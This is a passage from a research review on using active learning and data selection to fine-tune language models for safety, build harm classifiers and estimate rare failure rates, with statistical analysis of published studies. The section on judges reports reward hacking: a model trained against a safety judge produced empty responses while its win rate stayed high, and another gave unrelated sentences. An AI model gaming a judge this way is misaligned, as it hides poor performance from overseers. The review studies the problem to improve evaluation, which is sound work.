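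The two methods that selected for a large gap beat random selection by a wide margin, and training on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs worked better than training on 60,000 random ones. Repeating the selection with five seeds changed their average gains very little. So selection can still help a lot when the pretrained model is strong, at least if the responses vary in quality. The benefit fell substantially when only the 15 largest models wrote the responses. Responses from a single model, as in the online experiments, probably vary even less.

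The method in the last row of the table uses no active learning. It always pairs a response from a 32-billion-parameter model with one from a 0.6-billion-parameter model and assumes the larger model's response is better. With DPO, it did at least as well as the active methods, but it did much worse with two other training algorithms and when used to train a reward model. Much of the benefit for DPO therefore comes from the gap in quality between the two responses and doesn't require estimating uncertainty.

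Large quality gaps can work well even though large margins did poorly in the experiment of Oh and colleagues, because the two are measured differently. Melikidze and colleagues used a separate reward model to find gaps, while Oh and colleagues used the rewards of the model in training. Working instructions for a burglary and a clear refusal differ greatly in quality, but a model that hasn't learned the difference may give them a margin of zero. Such a pair would have a reliable label and also produce a large training update.

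Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Alignment Data Map for Efficient Preference Data Selection and Diagnosis*, prefer the opposite kind of pair, in which the two responses are good and similar in quality. They selected a third of UltraFeedback by this rule and trained Llama 3 8B on it. Over three seeds, the model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of general preference, was 16.8%, compared with 13.2% when trained on a random third. On two other tests, the difference from random was within the spread between seeds. They report no safety measure and select from a fixed dataset using outside quality scores, so their result is weak evidence about active learning for safety.

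### When another judge scores the result

A reward model only approximates what developers want, and training can exploit its mistakes. If a judge gives high scores to some worthless responses, selecting pairs that strongly affect those scores may help the model learn faster to produce such responses. The model's scores from that judge then rise, but the gain can disappear when a different judge scores the same responses.

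In an extreme example, Oh and colleagues trained Gemma 2B with Beaver as the judge. The average response shrank from 206 characters to zero, and by step 500 all 16 sampled responses were empty, yet the win rate was still above 70%. An empty response is never harmful, so a safety judge may well score it above a clumsy answer, but a helpfulness judge presumably would not.

The choice of judge also changed which selection method looked better. On UltraFeedback prompts, random selection led on all three smaller models when DeBERTa was the judge and trailed on all three when Skywork was. Failed runs account for part of this reversal. Each judge also labelled the training data, so the two judges were scoring differently trained models.

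*ActiveDPO* is exposed to the same problem because one reward model both labelled its training pairs and scored its results. For the question-answering task, that reward model was the version of DeBERTa that Oh and colleagues used as their weak judge. They saw win rates above 90% under this judge alongside large losses of accuracy, and one of their Llama models answered questions with unrelated sentences. Lin and colleagues' models may not have failed this way, but average reward alone would not show whether they had. Scoring the models with a second judge and a few standard benchmarks would be a much stronger test.

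A judge that ranks responses more accurately can still give worse labels for training. Melikidze and colleagues found that a Skywork reward model scored higher than their chosen language-model judge on a benchmark for judges, but in early experiments, models fine-tuned on the reward model's labels were much worse.

### Evidence on harmful outputs

Only Oh and colleagues compare active and random selection on preferences about safety, in their harmlessness runs, and they don't report an attack success rate or an over-refusal rate. The prompt for the GPT-5 judges lists harmlessness as one of six criteria, alongside helpfulness, accuracy, completeness, clarity and appropriateness. A model could therefore have a lower win rate than its rival while giving fewer harmful responses. Random selection's large lead with GPT-5-mini as the judge shows that its responses were better overall by that judge's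 standards, but not that they were safer.

Two other experiments do measure attack success, but neither uses active learning. *DOG-DPO* (Zhang, Nian and colleagues, 2026) selects 30,000 of 259,000 labelled safety pairs. It represents each pair by the difference between a model's internal activity on the preferred response and on the rejected one, then chooses pairs whose differences point in varied directions. The paper reports that training on this 11.6% recovered most of the safety gain from the full set. Selection happens once, before training, and requires pairs that are already labelled.

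Kumar and colleagues, whose easy-to-hard ordering reduced attack success, also found that it lowered the rate of harmful responses to unfamiliar prompts by 13.6 percentage points compared with the same pairs in random order. Their method matched random order with 75% of the data. They score a pair as easy if the model's own response is closer in meaning to the safe response than to the unsafe one. They started from models whose safety training had been deliberately removed, so there was more harmful behaviour to correct than in most models that developers would fine-tune.

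Kumar and colleagues had to fix the labels before training. In PKU-SafeRLHF, a common safety dataset, they found that 82.2% of the preferred responses were unsafe, because the label marks only which of two responses is safer. In the part of HH-RLHF they used, 87.2% of the rejected responses were safe, because annotators often rejected responses for being unhelpful.

Online training has a similar weakness on prompts that the model always answers harmfully. Both responses in each pair come from the model, so both are harmful, and the label only shows which is less harmful.

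Faulty labels also make random selection easier to beat, as bad examples do in supervised fine-tuning. If 1,000 pairs were drawn at random from the unrepaired PKU-SafeRLHF dataset, the preferred response would be safe in only about 178.

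## Does active learning help classifiers catch rare kinds of harmful text?

Active learning finds far more examples of rare harmful text than random labelling does, and several experiments report better classifiers as a result. However, more examples don't guarantee a better classifier. In the most careful test on rare hate speech, choosing examples by the standard uncertainty score did worse than choosing them at random.

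### Filters and judges

While a language model is in use, classifiers filter out the prompts and responses they score as harmful. They also act as judges that label responses during training and testing, as three safety classifiers did for Gupta and colleagues. If a judge misses every harmful answer to a prompt, that prompt gets a harmful rate of zero, and a method that selects by harmful rate will drop it. The training data can then lack the kinds of harm that the judge misses.

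Training a classifier is also closer to the task active learning was designed for than safety fine-tuning is. Developers fix the set of labels in advance, have a huge stream of unlabelled text, and don't need to write target responses. The harmful texts they want are rare. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes how OpenAI built its moderation classifier. In a sample of user prompts, 0.04% included self-harm and 0.017% included hateful threats. At those rates, annotators would have to label about 250,000 random prompts to find 100 that include self-harm, and nearly 600,000 to find 100 with hateful threats.

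### OpenAI's moderation pipeline

Each round of the pipeline starts with a large random sample of production traffic. The team masks personal information and runs the latest classifier on the sample, which gives each text a score for eight categories of harm. They then choose texts for labelling by three routes at once:

- a random draw, which keeps part of the training data representative of real traffic
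- a random draw from texts that score above a threshold in some category, which are probably harmful
- uncertainty sampling, which takes the texts with scores closest to 0.5.

The final step is to combine the three sets and reweight the data so that large groups of similar origin don't dominate. Each group's weight is proportional to the square root of its size, so a group 100 times as large as another gets only ten times the weight.

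The first round of active learning needs a classifier that already recognises the categories, but public datasets had few examples of some of them, including self-harm. The team used the language model GPT-3 to write the missing examples. Some subcategories were still short of examples after several rounds, so the team gave GPT-3 real examples to imitate and had annotators label the results.

Markov and colleagues tested the pipeline by training one classifier with it and another with random sampling. Both started with 6,000 labelled public examples. In each of three rounds, they scored 500,000 production texts and added about 2,000 of them to the training data. The table shows how many of the added texts belonged to each category.

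| Category | Random | Active | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 1.49% | 25.53% | 17.1 |
| Sexual content involving minors | 0.24% | 2.42% | 10.1 |
| Hate | 0.17% | 3.09% | 18.2 |
| Hateful threats | 0.03% | 0.67% | 22.3 |
| Violence | 0.48% | 9.92% | 20.7 |
| Extremely graphic violence | 0.25% | 4.27% | 17.1 |
| Self-harm | 0.09% | 1.85% | 20.6 |
| Harassment | 0.55% | 6.41% | 11.7 |

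About 40% of the actively selected texts belonged to at least one category, compared with 3.4% of the random ones. If these shares cover all three rounds, the random arm contained about five self-harm texts and about two hateful threats, while the active arm contained about 111 and 40. The ratio for hateful threats, the highest in the table, is therefore very imprecise, since one more threat in the random arm would have reduced it to about 13.

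The classifier trained on actively selected texts also improved more in every category. The measure was the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a classifier that ranks every harmful text above every harmless one. Markov and colleagues report up to tenfold improvements for rare categories, but a tenfold improvement is possible only if the starting score was 0.1 or less. The validation set had about 5,500 production texts. If they were a random sample, only about five included self-harm and two included hateful threats, so the scores for the rarest categories would be very noisy.

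The experiment tests all three routes together, so it doesn't show how much uncertainty sampling contributed. The threshold route may have found most of the harmful texts, because it selects texts the classifier already scores as harmful. The team did not try selecting for diversity, which would have taken too much computation.

Using labelled text from real traffic may matter more than how that text is chosen. In another experiment, a classifier trained only on public data scored 0.063 on self-harm. Adding 69,000 synthetic examples raised the score to 0.086, and then adding 60,000 labelled production texts raised it to 0.621. The active learning pipeline had presumably selected the production texts, so this last increase reflects both real traffic and selection.

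### Uncertainty sampling when abuse is rare

Researchers can run controlled tests more cheaply by hiding the labels of an existing dataset and revealing each one only when a method selects that text. Kirk, Vidgen and Hale (2022), in *Is More Data Better?*, did this with Wikipedia comments and tweets. They built pools of 20,000 texts in which 50%, 10% or 5% were abusive. They then trained a small language model to classify the texts, starting with 20 examples found with keywords and adding 50 labeled examples at a time.

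They scored the classifiers with F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged texts that are truly abusive) and recall (the share of abusive texts that the classifier flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Uncertainty sampling beat random sampling in every pool, and by more when abuse was rarer. In the Wikipedia pools with 5% and 10% abuse, it needed 170 to 220 labels to reach 90% of the F1 that the model achieved with all 20,000 labels. Random sampling needed 100 to 150 more, so each selected label replaced roughly 1.5 to 1.9 random ones. Uncertainty sampling also raised the best F1 by 2 to 4 points out of 100.

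In the 5% Wikipedia pool, training on 2,000 or fewer selected texts gave an F1 of 85.5, compared with 80.7 for training on the whole pool. Kirk and colleagues attribute the improvement to uncertainty sampling choosing abusive and harmless texts in more equal numbers. If they are right, developers might get part of the gain by sampling evenly from texts that a rough classifier flags and texts that it passes. The abuse in both datasets was mostly explicit, which makes it easier to learn from a few hundred examples.

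Silcock and Löwe (2026), in *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, tested target classes as rare as about 1% of the data and found that the benefit of active learning depends on the task. The two tasks were finding world news among other articles and finding hate speech against religious groups among social media comments. Each run started with 50 positive and 50 negative examples and added 1,000 labels over ten rounds. They repeated every experiment 25 times, far more than is usual in this literature.

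They also tested whether a method could recover from a biased starting set. For hate speech, they drew all 50 positive starting examples from comments about Muslims, much as a keyword search might, and measured recall on hate speech against other religions. The table gives F1 out of 100 for representative starting sets, then recall for the biased set.

| Selection method | F1, news | F1, hate speech | Recall, group in biased start | Recall, missing groups |
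|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 52 | 13 | 49% | 17% |
| Uncertainty | 69 | 5 | 10% | 2% |
| Disagreement between model versions | 68 | 8 | 23% | 9% |
| Core-set | 63 | 11 | 30% | 16% |
| Diverse gradients | 66 | 9 | 22% | 10% |
| Discriminative | 58 | 19 | 53% | 55% |

The discriminative method trains a second classifier to tell labelled texts from unlabelled ones, then chooses the texts least like those already labelled. It does not use the first classifier's estimate of whether a text is hateful. When it started from the biased data, it found 101 hateful comments, 94 of them about the missing groups.

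Uncertainty sampling found 69 hateful comments from the same starting point, whereas a random draw of 1,000 comments would contain about 12. Yet the classifier trained on the random draw caught 31% of the hate speech in the test set, while the one trained with uncertainty sampling caught 6%. A large increase in harmful examples, like the one OpenAI reported, is therefore not enough to show that a classifier has improved.

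Silcock and Löwe say recall was low on groups missing from the starting set because the classifier was confident that those comments were harmless, so uncertainty sampling didn't choose them. This can't be the whole explanation, because recall was also much lower than with random sampling on the group that was in the starting set, and F1 was lower even when the starting set was representative. Part of the gap might come from where each classifier's cut-off lies. If a classifier ranks comments well but gives most hateful ones a probability just below the cut-off, its F1 will be low, but the area under its precision–recall curve will still be high.

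Uncertainty sampling did well on news, where the target class was also 1% of the data, so rarity alone doesn't explain its failure on hate speech. The news classifier started out much more accurate. Of the unlabelled articles it assigned to the target class, 50% to 60% belonged there, compared with about 10% of the comments in the hate speech task. When a classifier's positive predictions are mostly wrong, its uncertainty is probably a poor guide to what annotators should label next. Even with the discriminative method, fewer than one in five of the comments the classifier flagged were hate speech against a religious group, which would make it unusable as an automatic filter.

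### Five emergency posts instead of two

Another way to reach rare categories is to group texts into clusters and choose some from each. Hassan and colleagues tested whether taking the most uncertain Reddit posts from each cluster gave a better classifier. They chose 100 posts by each method, in five rounds of 20, and trained models on them with and without variations written by GPT-3.5-turbo. The table gives the number of original emergency posts each method found and the best macro F1 among five small language models. Macro F1 averages the F1 scores for the six classes, so the rare emergency class counts for a sixth of it.

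| Method | Emergency posts | Best macro F1, original posts | Best macro F1, with variations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2 | 64.2 | 67.2 |
| Highest entropy | 4 | 64.2 | 68.2 |
| Core-set | 0 | 63.7 | 66.5 |
| Highest entropy in each cluster | 5 | 64.3 | 71.6 |

These scores come from the detailed results. The discussion in the paper gives slightly different ones, including 66.0 for random.

Across the five models, the clustered method beat random selection by an average of 3.8 points of macro F1, both with and without the variations. Without the variations, the three models that did worst on random posts gained 3 to 9 points and the other two barely changed, so the best scores were almost equal. With the variations, the clustered method led on four of the five models, including the best one. Its accuracy was only 0.4 points higher on average, which suggests that most of the benefit was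 in small classes. The best model trained on random posts had an accuracy of 78.9% and a macro F1 of 67.2, about what a model would score if it did fairly well on the other five classes and missed nearly every emergency. If that is what happened, recognising even a few emergencies would raise macro F1 noticeably.

This improvement rests on very few emergency posts. A random draw of 100 posts would include five or more emergencies about 18% of the time, so chance could easily explain the difference between two and five. All four training sets also shared 150 randomly chosen starting posts, five of which were emergencies, so the comparison was between seven original emergency posts and ten. Building several training sets with each method would show whether the improvement is reliable.

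The selected data also helped models that had played no part in choosing it. A version of BERT, an early language model, supplied the uncertainty scores, but a different model, RoBERTa, performed best. A team could therefore choose texts with a small classifier and later train a better one on the same labels.

### Google's experts and crowd workers

The largest claimed reduction in training data comes from Google's work on unsafe advertisements. Krause and Chang (2025) report in *Achieving 10,000x training data reduction with high-fidelity labels* that they cut the training set from 100,000 examples to fewer than 500 while improving agreement with human experts by up to 65%.

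Their method starts with a language model that hasn't been trained on the task, which labels a large set of advertisements using a written description of, say, clickbait. The team clusters the ads labelled clickbait and the ads labelled benign separately, then looks for clusters that overlap. Within each overlap, they find pairs of ads that are close together but have different labels, and send these pairs to experts. If there are too many pairs, they favour those that cover more of the space. They use at least half of the expert labels for training and the rest for testing, then start the next round with the retrained model.

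Krause and Chang measure agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by chance:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is how often two raters agree and pₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If each rater calls 95% of ads benign, they would agree on 90.5% of ads by chance, so raters who actually agree on 95% have a kappa of only 0.47. The table compares models trained on about 100,000 labels from crowd workers with models trained on 250 to 450 selected expert labels. The last column shows the experts' agreement with each other.

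| Task | Model size | Crowd labels | Selected expert labels | Between experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier | 1.8 billion | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.81 |
| Easier | 3.25 billion | 0.36 | 0.56 | 0.81 |
| Harder | 1.8 billion | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.78 |
| Harder | 3.25 billion | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0.78 |

Only the larger model improved. The 65% figure is its increase from 0.23 to 0.38 on the harder task, which closed about a quarter of the gap to the experts. The smaller model didn't improve, but it did about as well with a few hundred expert labels as with 100,000 crowd labels. These experiments used 220 to 400 times fewer examples. The "10,000x" in the title refers to larger production models, for which the post gives no detailed results.

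The experiment can't show how much of the gain came from selection, because the label source changed too. Crowd workers agreed with the experts only moderately, with a kappa of 0.59 on the easier task and 0.41 on the harder one. Krause and Chang say that labels need a kappa above about 0.8 to outperform crowd labels reliably, which suggests that label quality accounts for a good part of the result. The share of positive examples also rose from about 5% to about 40%.

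A comparison set of 400 randomly drawn ads labeled by experts would separate the effect of selection from that of label quality, but it would be a weak baseline because it would contain only about 20 positive examples if 5% of ads were positive. A fairer test would have experts label 200 random ads that the first model flagged and 200 that it did not flag. If the selected pairs still did better, the advantage would come from choosing ads near the boundary.

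The test examples also came from the selection process, so they were mostly hard cases of the kind the curated models had trained on. The results may not hold for ordinary traffic, where fewer than 1% of ads are clickbait. The test sets were also small, with about 250 examples for the easier task and 150 for the harder one. Assuming 40% of the labels are positive and the two models' errors are independent, the 95% interval for the larger model's gain is roughly 0.04 to 0.36 on the easier task and −0.07 to 0.37 on the harder one.

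*Scaling Up LLM Reviews for Google Ads Content Moderation* (Fuxman, Chia and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier Google system that reduces the number of reviews instead of the number of training labels. It groups similar ads, has a language model review one ad from each group, and applies that decision to the rest. This cut reviews by a factor of more than 1,000 and caught twice as many violations as an older model that didn't use a language model. The system could still miss a rare violation if the ad reviewed from its group was harmless.

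### Searching outward from known examples

Some ads are offensive only in context. *Enhancing User Safety* (Kumar, Xi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an ad for a "Night Out Dress" that appears when someone searches for a graduation dress for an eight-year-old. Offensive pairs of searches and ads are so rare that human raters struggle to stay focused while looking for them.

The Google team started with ads that raters had labelled offensive and linked them to others with similar images or landing pages. They spread the "offensive" label along these links and used the ads that passed a threshold to find borderline pairs. Human raters labelled several thousand of these pairs to help train a large "teacher" model. The teacher then labelled millions more pairs to train a smaller "student" model that was fast enough to run on live traffic.

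In a live test, the student reduced the number of offensive pairs shown to users by more than 80% compared with the previous filter, with the same rate of false alarms. This is one of the few results from a deployed system, but it doesn't isolate the effect of choosing better training examples, because the filters differed in other ways. The previous filter was a shallow model trained only on human labels, while the new one had a different architecture and learned from a much larger model. The live results were also judged by a model that, like the teacher, was based on Gemini. The judge and teacher had different designs but could still make some of the same mistakes.

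The search for similar ads relies on known examples and fixed measures of similarity instead of the current model's uncertainty, so it is also not active learning in the full sense. It can find offensive ads with new wording if their images or landing pages resemble those of known ones. An offensive ad with no such resemblance would have to enter the training data another way, such as through the team's ordinary sampling of ads that users saw and ads that existing filters rejected.

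## Can selection miss rare failure modes, and would a test show it?

Active learning can miss a rare failure mode, which is a small group of similar prompts on which the model fails for the same reason. The tests that developers normally run are too small to show the miss. Uniform collection also misses rare failure modes, but developers can calculate the chance of a miss, which falls as the budget grows. With active learning, that chance depends on the current model's mistakes, and collecting more labels may not reduce it.

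### A group that never gets labelled

Dasgupta calls this problem sampling bias and considers it the most fundamental challenge in active learning. The first items to be labeled are chosen at random and reflect the whole pool, but each later choice depends on the classifier's current predictions, so the training data looks less and less like the pool. In his example, every item falls into one of four groups on a line, and the classifier can only set a threshold and label everything to the right of it harmful.

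| Group, left to right | Share of items | True label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45% | harmless |
| 2 | 5% | harmful |
| 3 | 5% | left half harmless, right half harmful |
| 4 | 45% | harmful |

The best threshold lies between groups 1 and 2. It mislabels only the left half of group 3, for an error of 2.5%. But a random seed of ten items has a 35% chance of containing nothing from groups 2 and 3. In that case, the classifier puts its threshold near the middle of the line, in group 3, and the learner requests the label of the item nearest the threshold. That item and every item it requests later are in group 3, so the threshold settles where the labels change in the middle of that group. The classifier then labels all of group 2 harmless, and its error stays at 5%, twice the best possible, however many labels the team collects.

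In Silcock and Löwe's experiment, a classifier trained with uncertainty sampling missed nearly all the hate speech against groups absent from the starting examples.

One remedy in Dasgupta's survey is to keep every classifier that fits the labels so far, instead of only the best one, and request a label wherever any of them disagree. In the example, thresholds on either side of group 2 fit the seed equally well, so group 2 gets labelled. A language model has far too many plausible versions to track this way, and comparing a few separately trained copies is only a rough substitute.

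Researchers have often ignored the statistical bias that active learning introduces. In *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021) looked at 15 highly cited papers on active learning for images with neural networks. Only two mentioned the bias, and neither corrected for it.

Selecting by harmful rate, as Gupta and colleagues do, avoids part of the problem, because judges check the model's responses to every prompt in the pool. The method can still miss a failure mode if no prompt in the pool represents it, if the judges overlook it, or if it shows up in too few rollouts.

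### The odds of finding a rare failure

If a failure mode makes up a share *s* of the pool, the chance that *n* uniform draws include at least one of its prompts is

1 − (1 − s)ⁿ

| Share of prompts | 150 draws | 200 draws | 1,000 draws | 5,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 78% | 87% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 14% | 18% | 63% | 99% |
| 0.01% | 1.5% | 2% | 10% | 39% |

A seed set of 150 randomly chosen examples, the size Hassan and colleagues used, would miss a failure mode that appears in 0.1% of the data 86% of the time. A team would need to draw about 3,000 examples uniformly for a 95% chance of including at least one that shows the failure, and one example may not be enough to correct it.

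Rare kinds of harm are often spread across unrelated failure modes. Suppose a category makes up 1% of prompts and consists of ten modes of 0.1% each. A thousand random draws would almost certainly include the category, but they would cover about six of the ten modes on average, and all ten only about 1% of the time. A keyword search finds more examples, but mostly from modes whose prompts contain the keywords. If the team trains and tests on results from the same search, the training and test sets have the same gaps.

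Selection can also miss a prompt that is in the pool, because the prompt looks safe. If the model fails on a prompt in 1% of rollouts, 64 rollouts will contain no failure 53% of the time. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 rollouts per prompt. For a pool of 5,000 prompts, that is 1.5 million responses, compared with 320,000 at 64 rollouts per prompt.

Gupta and colleagues dropped prompts that had no failures in 64 rollouts, so their filter must have missed some failures of this kind. About 466 of the prompts they kept for the 8B model had failed exactly once. Dividing that count by the 64 rollouts is a standard way to get a rough estimate of how many harmful responses one more rollout of each dropped prompt would have produced. The result is about seven from 2,607 prompts, an average failure rate of roughly 0.3%.

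Ranking prompts by harmful rate leaves a bigger gap in coverage of rare failure modes than the filter does. Suppose that five of the 5,000 prompts belong to a failure mode that appears in 1% of their rollouts. Prompts in the hardest half of the 8B model's pool had at least about six failures in 64 rollouts. The chance that any of the five would reach that level and enter the hard training set is about 1 in 4,000. A random half of the filtered pool would include at least one of them about 74% of the time, as would a random draw of the same size from the original 5,000.

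Leaving these prompts out can be sensible, since each rarely causes harm and the budget is limited. But if users ask a question a million times, a 1% failure rate means 10,000 harmful answers. A score that combined the harmful rate with how often users send similar prompts would rank this failure mode much higher.

### Category quotas and clusters

The simplest way to protect rare categories is to give each one a quota, as Pham and colleagues do with stratified sampling. With a budget of 1,000 examples and 14 categories, each category gets about 71, however rare it is, provided the pool contains that many.

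A quota can still miss a rare failure mode inside a large category. If a mode makes up 0.1% of the pool and its category makes up 10%, the mode accounts for 1% of the category. A quota of 71 draws then has a 51% chance of including it, compared with 63% for a thousand draws from the whole pool. If the category makes up only 1% of the pool, the mode accounts for a tenth of it, and the quota will almost certainly include it. Quotas therefore move effort from large categories to small ones, which helps only if the categories match the way the model fails. They would not match if, for example, the model failed whenever a request was written as a legal contract, because that failure could occur in every category of harm.

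Two experiments on protecting safety during later fine-tuning suggest that it matters which categories the safety examples leave out. *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) uses the gradients of safety examples to limit the damage that fine-tuning does to the safety of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Examples from a single category usually cut attack success in that category to near zero, but they did not always protect other categories. General-purpose safety examples worked across a wide range of categories. A model can therefore be protected in some categories that its safety examples leave out, and the wording of the examples may matter as much as the number of categories they cover.

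*When Safety Geometry Collapses* (2026) describes a similar defence for WildGuard, a safety classifier. Ordinary fine-tuning raised attack success in 14 of 22 harm categories. On physical harm, attack success was 0% before and after fine-tuning, but 10% when the team applied the defence. The paper attributes this to the safety set having too few prompts about physical harm, and recommends choosing the prompts by category. This result covers only one category, and one failure in ten test prompts would be enough to give 10%.

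Clustering replaces the list of categories with groups found in the data. If a team splits the pool into *k* clusters of similar size and takes one prompt from each, a failure mode can fill its own cluster only if it makes up at least about 1/*k* of the pool. With 1,000 clusters, a mode that makes up 0.1% of the pool could in principle have its own cluster and so be certain to be included, whereas 1,000 random draws would miss it 37% of the time. This requires embeddings that place the mode's prompts close together and away from everything else, which is usually the case when the prompts share a subject but may not be when they share only a reason for failure.

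### A uniform share of the budget

Another remedy is to reserve part of the budget for uniform draws and choose the rest by acquisition score. OpenAI's moderation pipeline includes such a random draw. The uniform draws set a minimum chance of finding each failure mode in the pool, however low the score ranks it. If 200 of 1,000 draws are uniform, that minimum is 87% for a mode that makes up 1% of the pool, but only 18% for one that makes up 0.1%.

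The uniform share also makes it possible to correct the bias with importance weights. Beygelzimer, Dasgupta and Langford, in *Importance Weighted Active Learning*, use such weights to make active learning statistically consistent, which means that with enough data it converges on the best available classifier. Each example's weight is the probability that a uniform draw would pick it, divided by the probability that the actual procedure would. If *u* is the uniform probability and *a* is the probability under the acquisition score, the weight is

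u / (εu + (1 − ε)a)

The denominator is never smaller than ε*u*, so no weight can exceed 1/ε. With ε = 0.2, the largest weight is 5, which goes to prompts that the score would never choose. Without a uniform share, some weights could be so large that a single example dominates training. Prompts with no chance of selection would have no usable weight.

Farquhar and colleagues adapt the weights to a pool from which each item can be drawn only once. For a pool of *N* items and a budget of *M*, the weight of the *m*th draw is

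v = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × [ 1/((N − m + 1)q) − 1 ]

Here *q* is the probability that the procedure picked that item at that step. Suppose *N* is 10,000 and *M* is 1,000. Each draw is uniform with probability 0.2 and otherwise takes the prompt with the highest score. The uniform draws would get weights between 4.6 and 5, and the top-scoring prompts would get weights of 0.1 or less. The 200 uniform draws would carry about 96% of the total weight, so the corrected training would be close to training on 200 random examples. A team can avoid this by drawing prompts with probabilities that rise with the score, instead of always taking the top one.

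Correcting the bias doesn't necessarily give a better model. Farquhar and colleagues found that the weights improved linear regression, a simple model that fits a straight line, but neural networks with about 80,000 parameters classified images the same or slightly worse with them. They suggest that two errors partly cancel. A large model fits its training data too well, which makes its loss on that data too low, while active learning picks unusually hard items, which makes the loss too high. The weights remove only the second error, so it no longer offsets the first.

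They did not test language models, but fine-tuning billions of parameters on a few hundred examples can also easily overfit. A team could reasonably keep the uniform share and leave out the weights. The random examples would still add some prompts that selection missed, although a failure mode with one example in 1,000 would barely affect the result.

### Why an ordinary test hides the loss

Suppose a model gives no harmful responses to *n* test prompts. The highest failure rate consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* for which (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, or about 3/*n*. For 2,000 prompts, this is 0.15%, so a model with a perfect score could still give about 1,500 harmful responses to a million similar prompts.

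Comparing two models takes far more prompts. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between failure rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, with a 5% two-sided risk of a false alarm, each model needs about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

prompts. About 1,200 per model would be enough to detect a difference like the one between Random-Mixed and Hard-Mixed on the 8B model (7.9% against 5.1%). Telling 0.1% from 0.05% takes about 47,000 per model, although the second model is twice as safe as the first.

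A more common problem is reporting one average test result for all kinds of harm. In a hypothetical example, the rare category makes up 1% of the test prompts.

| Training set | Common categories | Rare category | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 8% | 2% | 7.94% |
| Selected | 5% | 20% | 5.15% |

The selected training set looks clearly better overall, but the failure rate in the rare category is ten times as high. In a test of 2,000 prompts, that means about four harmful responses in the category instead of none or one. A team that read only the average would conclude that selection had made the model safer. Gupta and colleagues report averages for each test set, so we can't tell from their results whether the gain from hard prompts was spread evenly.

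Research on ordinary classifiers shows that selection can miss rare failure modes. *DRoP* (2024) compares data pruning methods, which keep only the training examples that a score ranks as most useful. Leading methods kept average accuracy high but considerably widened the accuracy gaps between classes. The effect depends on how much data remains, since earlier work cited in *DRoP* found that weak classes improved when pruning by one difficulty score kept 80% to 90% of the data. Safety selection usually keeps a much smaller share, which makes the risk greater.

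*DRoP* reports the accuracy of the worst class alongside the average, and safety evaluations could do the same. But the worst result is noisy when categories are small. Suppose a model has a true failure rate of 5% in each of 14 categories, and the test has 50 prompts per category. Chance alone would give the worst category a measured rate of 10% or more about 78% of the time. A fair comparison needs enough prompts in each category, or a second test of whichever category looked worst.

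Developers can also use selection to make the test more sensitive. They test more of the prompts that are likely to cause failures, then weight the results to recover the overall failure rate. Farquhar and colleagues recommend their weights for evaluation, where overfitting no longer interferes. Suppose the true failure rate is 0.1% and a rough classifier flags 1% of prompts, which contain 90% of the failures. A weighted test with 1,000 flagged and 1,000 unflagged prompts is about as precise as a uniform test with 9,300 prompts. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from failures that the classifier didn't flag.

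This only works if every prompt has some chance of entering the test. Farquhar and colleagues show that when a procedure can never select some items, the estimate falls short by exactly those items' contribution to the average loss. If the excluded items are a failure mode that makes up 0.1% of prompts, and the model fails on all of them, the measured failure rate will be 0.1 percentage points too low, and a larger test won't fix that.

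### Estimating rare failures from small samples

Most safety tests record only whether one response to each prompt was harmful. Estimating the probability of a harmful response gives more information, because a prompt with a 1% chance of producing one and a prompt with a one-in-a-billion chance would both usually pass a single try. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, demonstrated this with 313 plainly harmful queries. They gave each query to five open models, first generating one response by choosing the most likely token at every step, and then sampling 10,000 responses. The table shows the share of queries that produced at least one harmful response.

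| Model | One response | 10,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

At this scale, a judge that wrongly flagged one harmless response in 10,000 would make a perfectly safe model appear to fail on 63% of queries. The low figure for Olmo suggests this judge is more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's responses, but false alarms could still account for part of the increase in the other rows.

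Sampling 10,000 responses to every prompt is expensive, so Angell and colleagues use importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity to make harmful responses more likely, sample from this unsafe version, and weight each harmful response by

(probability under the original model) / (probability under the unsafe model)

Suppose the original model gives a certain harmful response once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version gives it once in 20. Each appearance then gets a weight of 0.002, and 0.002 × 1/20 recovers the true rate of 0.0001. The method matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer responses. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that needs no unsafe version. It samples only from the original model and repeatedly shifts effort to partly written responses that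 seem to be becoming harmful.

Both methods estimate the risk of a prompt that the team already has. Angell and colleagues found that even innocent rewording could change this risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one prompt is a poor guide to the risk of similar prompts.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict the risk from prompts that nobody has tested. They start from each test prompt's elicitation probability, *p*, which is the chance that the model responds with the behaviour in question. They convert it to a score:

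ψ = −log(−log p)

In many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts that exceed a given score falls roughly in a straight line at high scores. Jones and colleagues fit that line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to predict the score of the riskiest prompt in a much larger set.

Suppose the riskiest 1 in 100 prompts have an elicitation probability of at least one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the riskiest 1 in 1,000 have at least one in 10,000 (10⁻⁴). The exponent has shrunk in size by a third, from 6 to 4. If the line holds, it shrinks by another third with every further tenfold increase in prompts. The riskiest of 10,000 prompts would then have an elicitation probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest of a million about 6.5%.

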